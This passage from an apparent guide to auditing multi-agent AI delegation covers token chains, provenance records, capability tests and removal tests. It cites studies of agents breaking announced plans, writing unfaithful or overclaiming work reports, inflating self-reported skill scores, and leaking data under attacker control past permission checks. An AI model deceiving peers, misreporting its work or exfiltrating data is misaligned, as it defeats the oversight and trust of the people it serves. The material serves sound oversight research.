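A grant can belong to several types at once, and B's is scoped, depth-bounded and temporal. Full delegation amounts to impersonation, so an auditor who finds it used for a routine report has reason to object even if nothing went wrong.

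Ibrahim and Li keep these permissions in a graph that changes as the agents work, whereas a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. An agent may open a file only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open that file, and only while it has an active session in the right part of the organisation. If the user moves to another department and loses access to the accounts, P, D and B lose it too. In simulations with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, checks took roughly twice as long on average as in the same system without agents, but the median time stayed below 7 milliseconds.

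They also prove that behind every permitted agent there is a person with the right access, but that person may be the wrong one. Suppose agent D works for both the treasurer, who may see the payroll, and the finance user, who may not, and has a session open for the treasurer. If D opens the payroll while working for the finance user, the condition in the proof is still satisfied because the treasurer has access. An auditor therefore has to check that the person at the top of the chain is the one who asked for this piece of work.

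### Checking the chain

The auditor starts from what the agents did and works back to the request, because working forward from the request would miss any action that nobody had planned.

1. **Match each action to a token.** The service's log should identify the token, and the agent that made the call should be the token's current actor. An action with no token is not always improper, but something else has to explain it.

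2. **Match each token to a grant.** The authorisation server's records should show which token the agent handed in and which policy the server applied. Repeating this leads from B's token to D's, from D's to P's, and from P's to the user's sign-in.

3. **Match each grant to the user's request.** A request for a cash report supports reading bank balances but not reading salaries. This step takes judgement, because users give agents instructions in ordinary language. South describes a payments protocol from Google, AP2, that keeps the user's instruction as a signed "Intent Mandate". A similar record for other tasks would leave less to guess.

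4. **Check the scope.** The action, the data and the destination must all fall within the token's permissions, and those must fall within the permissions of the token before it.

5. **Check the expiry.** What counts is whether the token was valid when the agent acted, not whether it is valid on the day of the audit.

6. **Check for revocation.** The auditor needs the time at which anyone cancelled any grant in the chain, and the time at which the service found out. Actions between the two point to a slow system more than to a disobedient agent.

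7. **Check the depth.** Each handover must fall within the number that the grant before it allowed. RFC 8693 has an optional field, "may_act", that names who may act for someone, but it does not limit the length of a chain, so that limit has to come from another part of the system.

Suppose the logs for the morning contain five entries.

| Time | Action | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | D's software reads the exchange-rate file | No token: the software has standing access to the folder |
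| 08:05 | D reads all balances | Passes every check |
| 08:28 | B reads the euro balances | Passes every check |
| 08:33 | B reads the dollar balances | Outside B's scope |
| 08:52 | B reads the euro balances again | B's token expired at 08:50 |

The 08:33 entry was unauthorised because D gave B access only to the euro balances, although D could read the dollar balances and might have let B read them too. The database was also at fault in the last two entries, because it should have refused both requests.

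### What the trace has to contain

These checks require records as well as tokens. Before each action, Muruaga's system records the action and its parameters, the agent and its permissions, the version of the policy in force, and the decision. If the system cannot reach the record store, it blocks the action.

Each record also includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous record. Editing or removing a record in the middle breaks the sequence. Deleting the most recent records does not, so Muruaga recommends publishing the latest hash from time to time and using a store that does not allow deletion. The records cover only actions that pass through the system's gateway, so an agent that reaches a file by another route leaves no record there.

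No single standard supplies everything an auditor needs.

| What the auditor needs | Where it can come from |
|---|---|
| The user, the current agent and earlier agents | The "sub" and nested "act" fields of RFC 8693 |
| Permissions and expiry | The token's "scope" and "exp" fields |
| The user's consent | Logs kept under FAPI, a strict OAuth profile for services such as banking |
| The time of a revocation | The Shared Signals Framework, which passes security events between services |
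| Which call led to which | OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests through software |
| The action, its parameters and the decision | The log of the gateway or service that handled the request |

OpenTelemetry gives each operation an identifier and records which operation started it. An auditor can use these records to rebuild the order of events across agents, but still has to connect the identifiers to tokens to show that anyone authorised the calls.

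Popular tools for building agents provide little of this unless a developer adds it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists eight requirements: authority that traces back to a person, authority that narrows at each handover, tokens that work only for whoever they were issued to, short token lifetimes, regular replacement of keys, revocation that spreads down the chain, a complete and tamper-evident audit record, and decisions made outside the language model. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, fully met the requirement for short token lifetimes and partly met five others. They lacked the two that matter most here, narrowing authority and the audit record.

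Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. They work for a company that sells a product for this purpose. They rated nine standards and found that none met all eight requirements, but their two tables give MCP different marks for key replacement, revocation and audit, so the individual marks are less reliable than the overall result. That result is plausible, since none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

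Their own remedy is a program that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every action. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an agent under an attacker's control could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The average of 1.5 is more informative because it stays the same however large the company gets, while the 8,100 only reflects the size of the simulated company. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a good reason to leave the checks out.

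### Permitted steps, forbidden results

A series of actions can pass every check and still do harm. Suppose agent W may read the company's balances and may also email its outside accountants. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let W send the balance of every account outside the company.

Muruaga's forbidden combinations address this problem. In 609 test cases that assumed an attacker already controlled the model, attempts to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the setting, and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate it. Across 949 cases, the system also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky steps and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

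The results also depend on a complete list of forbidden pairs. In a separate set of 544 data-theft cases, the full list blocked every one, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. The system does not keep an agent's history after a session ends, so an agent that read the accounts in one session and emailed them in the next would not be blocked. An auditor can catch this by joining the sessions, provided the trace identifies the agent the same way in each.

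Permission checks alone cannot prevent some leaks. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard in 90 simulated office tasks, 45 of them under attack. Data leaked in 38 of the attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents using it also completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could see.

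Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this remainder is unavoidable. Their result covers any system that bases its decisions on who is acting, the purpose, the kind of data, the operation, the destination and whose grant the actor is using, but does not check the content or amount of the data. If such a system permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, a message containing a secret can match it on all six points, so the system must permit that too. For example, if W may post a cash summary on a page that suppliers can read, its permissions cannot stop it from posting the company's overdraft limit there.

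In a smaller test, a monitor that inspected content and blocked any message containing the secret prevented every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that a system needs both kinds of check. In an audit, clean permissions are therefore no evidence that nothing leaked, and someone has to read what was sent to visible destinations.

In another test, only the first grant in the chain was varied, and the rest of DelegateGuard stayed the same. None of 45 attacks succeeded when the grant was well drawn, but 30 succeeded when it included one extra outside destination for convenience. Every later handover had obeyed the narrowing rule, so an auditor who checked only the handovers would have found nothing wrong. The first grant, from the user to P, therefore deserves the closest scrutiny.

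### Whose work the result rested on

The 08:02 entry is still unexplained. D's software read the exchange-rate file under its standing access, and the file server may have logged the read. But R gave D no permission and received none from it, so R doesn't appear in any token. If all the other entries had been in order, the auditor could have traced every use of the accounts to the user without learning that the report depended on R.

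Better tokens would not fix this, because influence does not always follow authority. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a document that affects an agent's reasoning without changing what the agent may do. Dantuluri and Sundi likewise separate control over what agents may do from control over which data may influence them, and hold that neither can replace the other. A complete authority record proves who had permission to act but not whose work the result relied on, so the unnoticed dependences on the auditor's map need another kind of evidence.

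Records of where data came from, known as provenance records, supply part of it. They attach to each piece of data a note of who or what produced it, when, and from which inputs. The World Wide Web Consortium published a general model for them, PROV, in 2013. PROV has one relation for data derived from other data and a different one for an agent acting on another's behalf, so an auditor can keep both in one graph without confusing them. On a morning when the report goes out as planned, the record might look like this:

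| Item | Produced by | Produced from |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange-rate file, version 212 | R, at 06:00 | Market data |
| Cash figures | D, at 08:40 | Account balances, exchange-rate file version 212 |
| Cash report | W, at 08:55 | Cash figures, last week's template |

The auditor reaches R in two steps by reading upwards from the report, although nobody asked R for anything. The version number matters as much as the name. If R changes the layout in version 213 and the figures go wrong the same day, the auditor can connect the two events from the record, but not from either agent's own log.

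DelegateGuard's design includes a simple form of this. It treats writing to shared memory as sending data, and data keep their labels when another agent reads them. The software that connects agents to a data source adds the labels, because an agent controlled by an attacker could leave them off. But the prototype assumes that labels survive when an agent transforms the data. When D multiplies a balance by a rate, the result can't be traced further back unless some program attaches R's label to it. For protecting finished documents, South points to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard attaches tamper-evident information about origin to digital files.

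Provenance records for language models tend to list too much. A program that multiplies two numbers has two inputs, but a model may have read forty documents before writing a sentence, and any of them could have shaped it. A record that lists all forty is accurate but of little use for finding the ones that mattered. Similarly, the record of D's read at 08:02 shows only that D's software opened the file. If every balance that week was already in euros, the exchange rates in the file had no effect on the result.

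The record can also list too little. On a morning when R's file works, the record leaves out the fallback, S, which the auditor can find only in the code.

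## Capabilities or stated intentions as evidence of dependence

Tokens and provenance records can both fail to show a link such as D's fallback to S, so the auditor also needs other evidence. The two main kinds are the agents' capabilities and their stated intentions, which often conflict, as they do about D's link to R.

### The case for capabilities

Dependence comes from what the agents can and cannot do, so D would need R or S even if none of the three had ever written a message. An auditor can examine the dependence directly by testing each agent's abilities, whereas D's plan shows only how D understands it.

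Tests of ability can also reveal dependencies that nobody has mentioned. These deserve the most attention because nobody has arranged a warning or a backup for them.

Testing an agent's capabilities also avoids relying on what the agent says. An agent may leave a supplier out of its plan to look self-sufficient, or try to attract work by exaggerating how much others need it. Passing a test shows that the agent can do the task, although it could fail on purpose. A second auditor can repeat the test and compare the results.

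### The case for stated intentions

When several agents can do a job, their abilities do not show which one another agent is counting on. Suppose the company has six agents that can write a summary. Tests would show that P could use any of them, but P's plan names W. An engineer who wants to shut W down would therefore need to check P's plan rather than the test results.

Capability tests cannot detect some kinds of reliance. For example, a coding agent that relies on another agent's nightly tests could run them itself, so a capability test would not show that it needs the other agent. Only its plan shows that it will skip its own tests tonight. A plan can also reveal a link before any log does, such as when an agent expects month-end help from another agent that has not run since the end of last month.

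Reading agents' statements is also quicker than testing the agents. Testing ten agents on twenty tasks, fifty times each, takes 10,000 runs, whereas somebody could read ten plans in an afternoon.

There is also good evidence that what a model writes before it acts affects what it does. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. Before the model answered, the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. An auditor who ignores a plan in an agent's reasoning is therefore ignoring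 a cause of the agent's behaviour.

### When every agent has the same skills

General-purpose models are a problem for the first position. If P, D, W and B all run on the same model, each can query a database, convert currencies and write a summary. None lacks a skill that another has, so an auditor who compares their skills will find no dependence. If the auditor instead looks for every agent that could help with a task, nearly every pair will count as dependent.

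The difference between such agents is usually access and time. D has a token for the accounts that W lacks. R can read a market data service that D cannot. B might be able to rebuild the cash figures from old bank statements, but not by 09:00. The auditor should therefore test each agent with its own tools, permissions and deadline. Benchmark scores normally come from a standard setup, so they measure something closer to skill alone.

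Even a careful test can give different results depending on what the auditor gives the agent. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of twelve models on 300 logic problems, with and without a written procedure for solving them. Developers often package such procedures as "skills" that an agent can load. GPT-5.4-mini solved 29% of the problems without the procedure and 81% with it, and GPT-5.4-nano went from 39% to 88%. Most of the other models' scores hardly changed. With an upper threshold of 0.8 for "has the power", an auditor would class both GPT-5.4 models as uncertain without the procedure and able with it.

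Both results are correct. The one that matches the agent's working setup belongs on the map, and the other shows how easily the company could end the dependence. But an auditor who adds a helpful procedure to the test, perhaps just to make the agent's answers easier to mark, may hide a real dependence.

Testing an agent on a similar task does not reliably show whether it can do the delegated one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied greatly even between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the differences. Even if D handles euro balances well, its work on dollar balances needs a separate test.

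### Private intentions and public checks

A more basic limit of stated intentions is that D cannot mention R if it has no information about R, even if D is as sincere and self-aware as Sichman and Demazeau assume.

Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, objects more broadly to basing checks on private mental states. Agents can only infer each other's goals and beliefs. When different people build and run the agents, no party can look inside all of them, so the parties cannot check a rule that depends on what an agent privately intended. A commitment, by contrast, comes from communication that both sides can point to.

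Singh illustrates the difference with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. This need not be deceptive, since the airline may have good reason to expect that 20 will not turn up. Anyone who inferred its commitments from its goals would wrongly conclude that some passengers had no claim to a seat.

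In another example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop Alessia from accepting someone else's offer. Alessia suspects this. Neither expects the sale to happen, yet Alessia can complain if Bianca does not deliver.

Shared beliefs are no easier to check. Falcone and Castelfranchi's strict delegation requires mutual beliefs, but Singh points out that agents cannot in general establish mutual beliefs by exchanging messages that may arrive at any time. If D confirms a task, D does not know whether P has received the confirmation. If P acknowledges it, P does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if D replies to that, D does not know whether P has received the reply.

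Singh partly accepts the objection that intentions still predict behaviour, agreeing that a commitment is more likely to be effective if the debtor also has the matching goal and is competent enough to achieve it. Suppose D has promised P figures by 09:00 tomorrow, but D's plan contains no step that would produce them. P has a valid claim against D but will probably get no figures. The promise is better evidence than the plan of what D owes, but worse evidence of what will happen.

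Singh's argument also concerns obligations more than needs. D and R owe each other nothing, so private evidence about that link would be useful if it were accurate. A company that audits its own agents can often read their instructions, plans and reasoning, which independent parties could not do. But it may not have the same access to another company's model. Hao and colleagues had to leave closed models out of their experiment because the public cannot see those models' reasoning.

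Statements can therefore still count as evidence despite the objection. How much weight to give them depends on their accuracy, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### How well agents know their own abilities

An agent that says "I can do this myself" is denying that it depends on another agent, and language models say this too readily. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

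In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts as they learned from their failures, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. The models chose sensibly given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from estimates that were too high.

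An agent's estimates are therefore more useful for ranking tasks than for deciding whether the agent can do them. An auditor can use the estimates to choose which tasks to test first, but should not record them in the map as measurements.

The overconfidence persists after the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and asked a second agent, built on the same model, to review each result.

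| Model | Average estimated chance of success, after review | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates of its chance of success, made before the work, averaged 99%. An auditor who believed them and used the cash report's threshold of 90% would record that Gemini had the power to do the tasks, though it failed them nearly four times out of five.

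Asking several agents whether an attempt will succeed adds little protection. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but were right in only 13% of those cases. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for problems, all three agreed on only 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. Agreement between models with the same bias is weak evidence that they are right, and an auditor learns more by asking what could go wrong than by asking whether the agent will succeed.

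Later models show the same tendency. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared agents' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on an easier set of tasks to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on a harder set.

Training can reduce overconfidence, however. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. The agent's stated confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and its success rate on the tasks did not fall. It learned to predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which particular attempts would fail. The clear results come from two simulated text environments and mostly from a model with 7 billion parameters. An agent trained this way would deserve more trust, but only because someone had first measured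 what it could do.

Some errors occur because an agent lacks information about its own setup. Tang and colleagues added a few sentences about when the assistant would run and what it could remember. This cut the four smaller models' failures nearly in half when the assistant had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler and failed to use it. An auditor could likewise give D an accurate description of its tools and permissions before asking what it depends on. D might then notice that it has no source of exchange rates, although it could not work out from the description that R maintains the file.

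### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might look there for the missing suppliers. D depends on R through a file, which makes R harder to find this way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models record an influence as readily when it comes through a tool as when it comes from the user.

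Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models information about someone's preferences, such as political views, and then asked a question on which those preferences might sway the answer. The information appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, this was less common when the information came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common when models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they had a summary.

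Hidden dependence among software agents arises largely through files and tool results, so an agent's reasoning is least informative where the auditor most needs it. The comparison is inexact because a model may have learned not to disclose that it is tailoring an opinion to please someone, but has no such reason to omit an exchange rate. Still, because 15 models showed the same result, an auditor should not treat an agent's failure to mention a supplier in its reasoning as evidence that it does not depend on that supplier.

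Telling the model to name its sources does not reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues did this, the gap in unrecorded influence between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording what came from the user.

Interviewing an agent afterwards can be even less informative. When the planted reasoning had changed a model's list, Hao and colleagues asked the model why the expected item was missing. The models disclosed the planted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible, but in only 1% to 18% if it was an outburst of hatred for humans. They often gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. A model's reasoning does not normally contain text planted by someone else, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. Still, the results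 suggest that what D wrote before an error is better evidence than what D says about the error later.

Hu and colleagues directly compared stated dependence with measured dependence. Each model solved a logic problem with the written procedure and again without it. After the model committed to its answer, the researchers asked whether it had used the procedure. The figures below cover 3,600 runs.

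| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in which the model claimed to have used the procedure | 95% |
| Runs in which removing the procedure changed the answer | about 34% |
| Claims of use that matched a changed answer | 32% |
| Changed answers for which the model had claimed use | 90% |

The models' claims covered most of the runs in which the procedure mattered, but only because the models claimed to use it in almost every run. The claims were right 32% of the time, about the same as if the runs had been chosen at random. A separate language model judged whether each run had used the procedure, and it was right about only 31% of the runs it picked out.

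Many of these claims may still have been honest. A model can follow a procedure faithfully and reach the answer it would have reached anyway. It then relies on the procedure without needing it, as with the coding agent and the nightly tests, so a truthful statement that a model relied on a procedure is poor evidence that it needed to.

This explanation does not cover what happened in teams. Hu and colleagues ran teams built on six models without giving any agent a procedure, and the teams still named a procedure or a source for one in 77% to 100% of the problems. The researchers also gave the procedure to a single agent in a team built on Qwen-14B and compared the results with and without it. Removing it changed the team's answer in 33% of the logic problems, and the team correctly named both the procedure and the agent that had it in almost none of those cases. If P reports that the figures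 rest on "D's rates skill", the auditor should check that the skill exists.

### From announcement to action

An agent's statements about its next action can be much more accurate. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and wrote their decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% by DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

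A program that tried to extract decisions from the surrounding prose got very different results, with apparent contradictions in 26% of Haiku's decisions and 22% of Gemini's. Most of these were the program's errors, because a player that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions but chooses one. An auditor who wants to know which agent P will use should ask P to put the name in a fixed field, and should be wary of contradictions that a program finds in free text.

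The reasons Haiku gave for its decisions were less reliable than the decisions themselves. In a further test, about a third of the errors that Wang could classify arose when Haiku stated a rule correctly, made a decision that did not follow from it, and then carried out that decision. So if P says "I will use W because W is the most accurate", the statement may be a good guide to what P does next even if accuracy is not the reason P does it.

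Agents in a poker game state a decision and act on it at once. Agents have more reason to depart from an announcement when it can influence others. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games over ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted, and it was free to act differently from what it had announced.

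| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.2 acted against its announcements most often when the group was splitting a restaurant bill and each agent could gain by ordering an expensive meal. It did so least often in a game where everyone's reward depended on the agent that made the least effort. A model's behavior can also change quickly within a game. In the restaurant game, Claude acted against all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second.

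The private plans were usually more informative. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's plan had already described the break more than 90% of the time. But in a game where one agent had to make a sacrifice for the whole group, GPT-5.2's plans described only 4.5% of the breaks in advance. Some breaks left the whole group better off, since Llama's agents often announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

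The agents in a finance department have less reason to mislead one another, so these rates are not forecasts for the cash report. But they show that an auditor cannot establish once and for all that a model keeps its word. They are also a reason to read an agent's private plan alongside its messages, because an auditor who sees only the messages knows no more about the agent's intentions than the other players do.

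A low failure rate does not by itself make a promise useful evidence. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge rated every agent's commitment to compliance as strong, yet between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs broke that commitment under pressure. An operator who relied on the promises would have been right most of the time, but could not have used them to identify the agents that later broke their word, because every agent had passed the same check.

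Reports written after the work have a different weakness, because they leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, action logs and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A summary would normally omit a routine file read, but here that read is the only sign that D depends on R.

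Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. If D's plan and report both leave out the exchange-rate file, the two omissions are therefore not fully independent evidence. The study does not establish how many of the reports' claims were false, because its automatic check for false claims too often gave different results from human readers.

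A misleading report may describe a real action but draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a start-up test using a stand-in for part of the real software. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt to start it hung.

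In a delegation chain, an overstated result can come to seem more authoritative as agents pass it up. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If P says that D checked the figures, P may only be repeating D's claim. The auditor should trace such a statement back to the check itself and count all the repetitions as one piece of evidence.

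### Claimed and attested skills

Evidence about capabilities may consist of the agents' own claims. For example, agents may advertise their skills in a directory with quality scores they supply themselves. An auditor who copies those scores into a table of capabilities is relying on what the agents say about themselves.

In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated the harm agents can do by overstating their abilities when they compete for work. The simulation had ten agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost exactly, and three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45. A program then chose an agent for each of 100 tasks.

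| How the program chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 |

The three exaggerating agents had the highest reported scores, so they got every task. The program did worse than random choice despite having more information, a result Prakash calls the provenance paradox.

Choosing agents by self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 combinations Prakash tested, which varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. The result for attested scores is a best case, because the simulation treated an agent's attested score as its true quality. In a small test with real Claude models and ten tasks, choosing by self-reported scores led to work rated 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. Choosing by attested scores also led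 to 9.30, so it avoided the harm from self-reported scores but did no better than random choice.

Prakash proposes labelling each score as self-claimed, observed during use, attested by a third party or measured on an outside benchmark. An auditor can use the same labels for every entry on the map. Each entry also needs a date, because a model update can make an old score wrong, and a task, because a good score for writing code is weak evidence of skill at summarising accounts.

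### A tally of ten agents

To compare the methods, suppose a company has ten agents. Each could depend on any of the other nine, which gives 90 ordered pairs. Eight of these are real dependences, with an either-or dependence on two suppliers counted as two pairs. A real auditor would not know the true total, so this comparison is possible only in an example.

Three auditors work separately. The first tests the agents' skills and flags every pair in which one agent could supply something the other lacks. The second flags every supplier named in the agents' plans and messages. The third also starts with skills tests but keeps only the pairs for which permissions, code or logs show a route from one agent to the other.

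| Evidence | Pairs flagged | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of true links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities alone | 30 | 7 | 7/30 = 23% | 7/8 = 88% |
| Statements alone | 6 | 5 | 5/6 = 83% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Capabilities and access records | 10 | 7 | 7/10 = 70% | 7/8 = 88% |

An auditor who relies on capabilities alone finds nearly every link but has to investigate 23 false alarms. An auditor who relies on stated intentions gets only one false alarm but misses three links, which may well be the ones nobody is watching. Adding access records to the capability evidence removes 20 of the 23 false alarms without losing a true link.

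Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge these methods, because an auditor who flagged nothing would be right about 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) but would have found no dependence. The auditor who tested capabilities alone would be right about only 66 pairs (73%).

Statements may still improve the results of the best of the three methods, the search for a missing skill. Suppose the link it missed is between two agents that share a daily limit on calls to a bank's service. The first can finish its work only if the second leaves enough calls unused. The search misses this link because the second agent supplies nothing, but the first agent's plan includes "run before the payments agent uses up the limit". Adding the statements to the search results raises the number of flags from 10 to at most 12, and the flags then include all eight links.

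These figures illustrate the calculation but don't measure how well each method works in practice. The third method's advantage also depends on what counts as an access record. The auditor has to include routes that an agent could use, such as D's fallback to S, as well as those it did use.

### Which evidence answers which question

To show that a dependence exists, an auditor should start from agents' capabilities rather than their stated intentions, though stated intentions are better evidence for other questions. This applies only if capability means what an agent can achieve with the access and time it actually has.

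| Question | Evidence to rely on | In the cash report |
|---|---|---|
| Does one agent depend on another? | Tests of capability, access records and the plan the agent actually follows, including any part written in code | D fails without outside rates, and its software can reach R's file and S |
| What does an agent believe about its dependence? | Its instructions, notes, plans and answers to questions | D's mention P and B but not R or S |
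| What did one agent delegate to another? | The messages between them | P asked D for the week's figures |

For weak delegation, the evidence is the delegator's plan.

When the evidence conflicts, the auditor should first check whether the sources bear on the same question. If tests and access records show a link that D never mentions, they do not contradict D. The link stays on the map, and D's silence shows that D has not noticed the dependence.

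If an agent names a supplier that seems unable to help, or that it has no apparent way to reach, the auditor should look for a route missing from the records, such as a shared folder or a person who copies files by hand. If no such route exists, the auditor should list the entry under the agent's beliefs, and someone should correct the instructions or notes that led to it.

An agent may say that it needs help and then pass the test alone. The auditor should check whether the test gave it more time, wider permissions or better instructions than it has at work. If not, the agent relies on the other agent without needing it, and a dotted line on the map is enough. When an agent says it can manage alone but repeatedly fails, the auditor should go by the test results.

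Messages and plans can conflict too. Suppose P asked D for "the figures" while P's plan relied on closing balances, and D sent midday ones. The message records what P asked for, and the plan shows why the answer caused trouble. Rewriting either to match the other would hide the misunderstanding, so the auditor should keep both as written.

Some conflicts will remain unresolved, especially when two suppliers have similar abilities and the agent has access to both. The auditor should then mark the link as disputed, note the evidence on each side, and find out what happens to the result when one supplier is unavailable.

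## Testing the map by removing and replacing agents

In a removal test, the auditor runs a task with an agent, runs it again without that agent or with a substitute, and compares how often the task succeeds. This is a good way to check a disputed link on the dependence map.

### How to run the test

To test how much the cash report depends on R, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Fix the task. The auditor picks 100 past mornings for which staff have since confirmed the correct cash total, and keeps the request, accounts and market data for each.
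2. Choose the measure of success before the first run. Here a run succeeds if the report is ready by 09:00 and its total matches the confirmed one.
3. Run the task with every agent present, in the same setup as the later runs. The live system's own record is not a fair baseline, because moving the agents to a test setup may change the results by itself.
4. Run the task without R.
5. Run it with a substitute for R, such as a simple script that downloads rates. If the substitute does as well, D needs a source of rates but not R in particular.
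6. Subtract the success rate without R from the success rate with it.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a single event in a run. It defines the effect of event e as U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]), where τ is the run and U is the score of its outcome. The auditor produces τ[e → ∅] by deleting the event and rerunning what follows.

The fourth step requires more than one test, because an agent can be absent in several ways. If the auditor deletes R's file, S takes over and the report should be almost unaffected. If the auditor stops R but leaves yesterday's file in place, D keeps using old rates and S never takes over. The auditor should test both cases, since agents that stop working often leave their last output behind.

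The difference in success rates also gives dependence a practical meaning when outcomes are uncertain. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) adapts Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust to systems where chance affects the outcome. As in the original theory, dependence is a belief held by the relying agent. A removal test can measure how much the other agent's presence actually changes the probability of success.

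That change can depend on the relying agent's own habits. In a game from the same paper, Alice has 10 dollars and may invest them with Bob, who can turn their combined money into 40 dollars and then share it equally or keep it all. If Alice's goal is to end up with 20 dollars, a Bob who shares raises her chance of success from zero to 90% when she invests 90% of the time, but only to 30% when she invests 30% of the time.

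The auditor faces the same problem with B. If D calls B on only 5 of the 100 mornings, when D's own connection to the bank is down, removing B can lower the overall success rate by at most 5 points, even if B is indispensable on those mornings. The auditor should therefore test B separately on those mornings.

### Live systems, copies and replays

The auditor can run the test in three settings.

| Setting | What the auditor does | Main advantage | Main cost or risk |
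|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Disconnects R on some real mornings | The real agents, services and deadlines are all present | Someone may act on a wrong report, and each morning provides only one run |
| Sandboxed copy | Runs copies of the agents with stand-ins for the bank and email | Hundreds of runs can take place without real payments or messages | Building the copy takes work, and it may leave out a link that nobody knows about |
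| Replay of a trace | Restores a recorded run at a chosen moment, changes one thing and lets the agents continue | Everything before the change is the same | The restored state may differ from the original |

A live test suits cases where failure would do little harm, such as GitHub's experiment with fewer handovers in its coding assistant. For a cash report, the auditor would normally test on a copy first.

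Just building the copy can show that the map is missing something, if the copy includes every agent on the map but fails where the live system works. In the cash report, a copy with only P, D, W and B would fail on its first morning because it would have no exchange rates.

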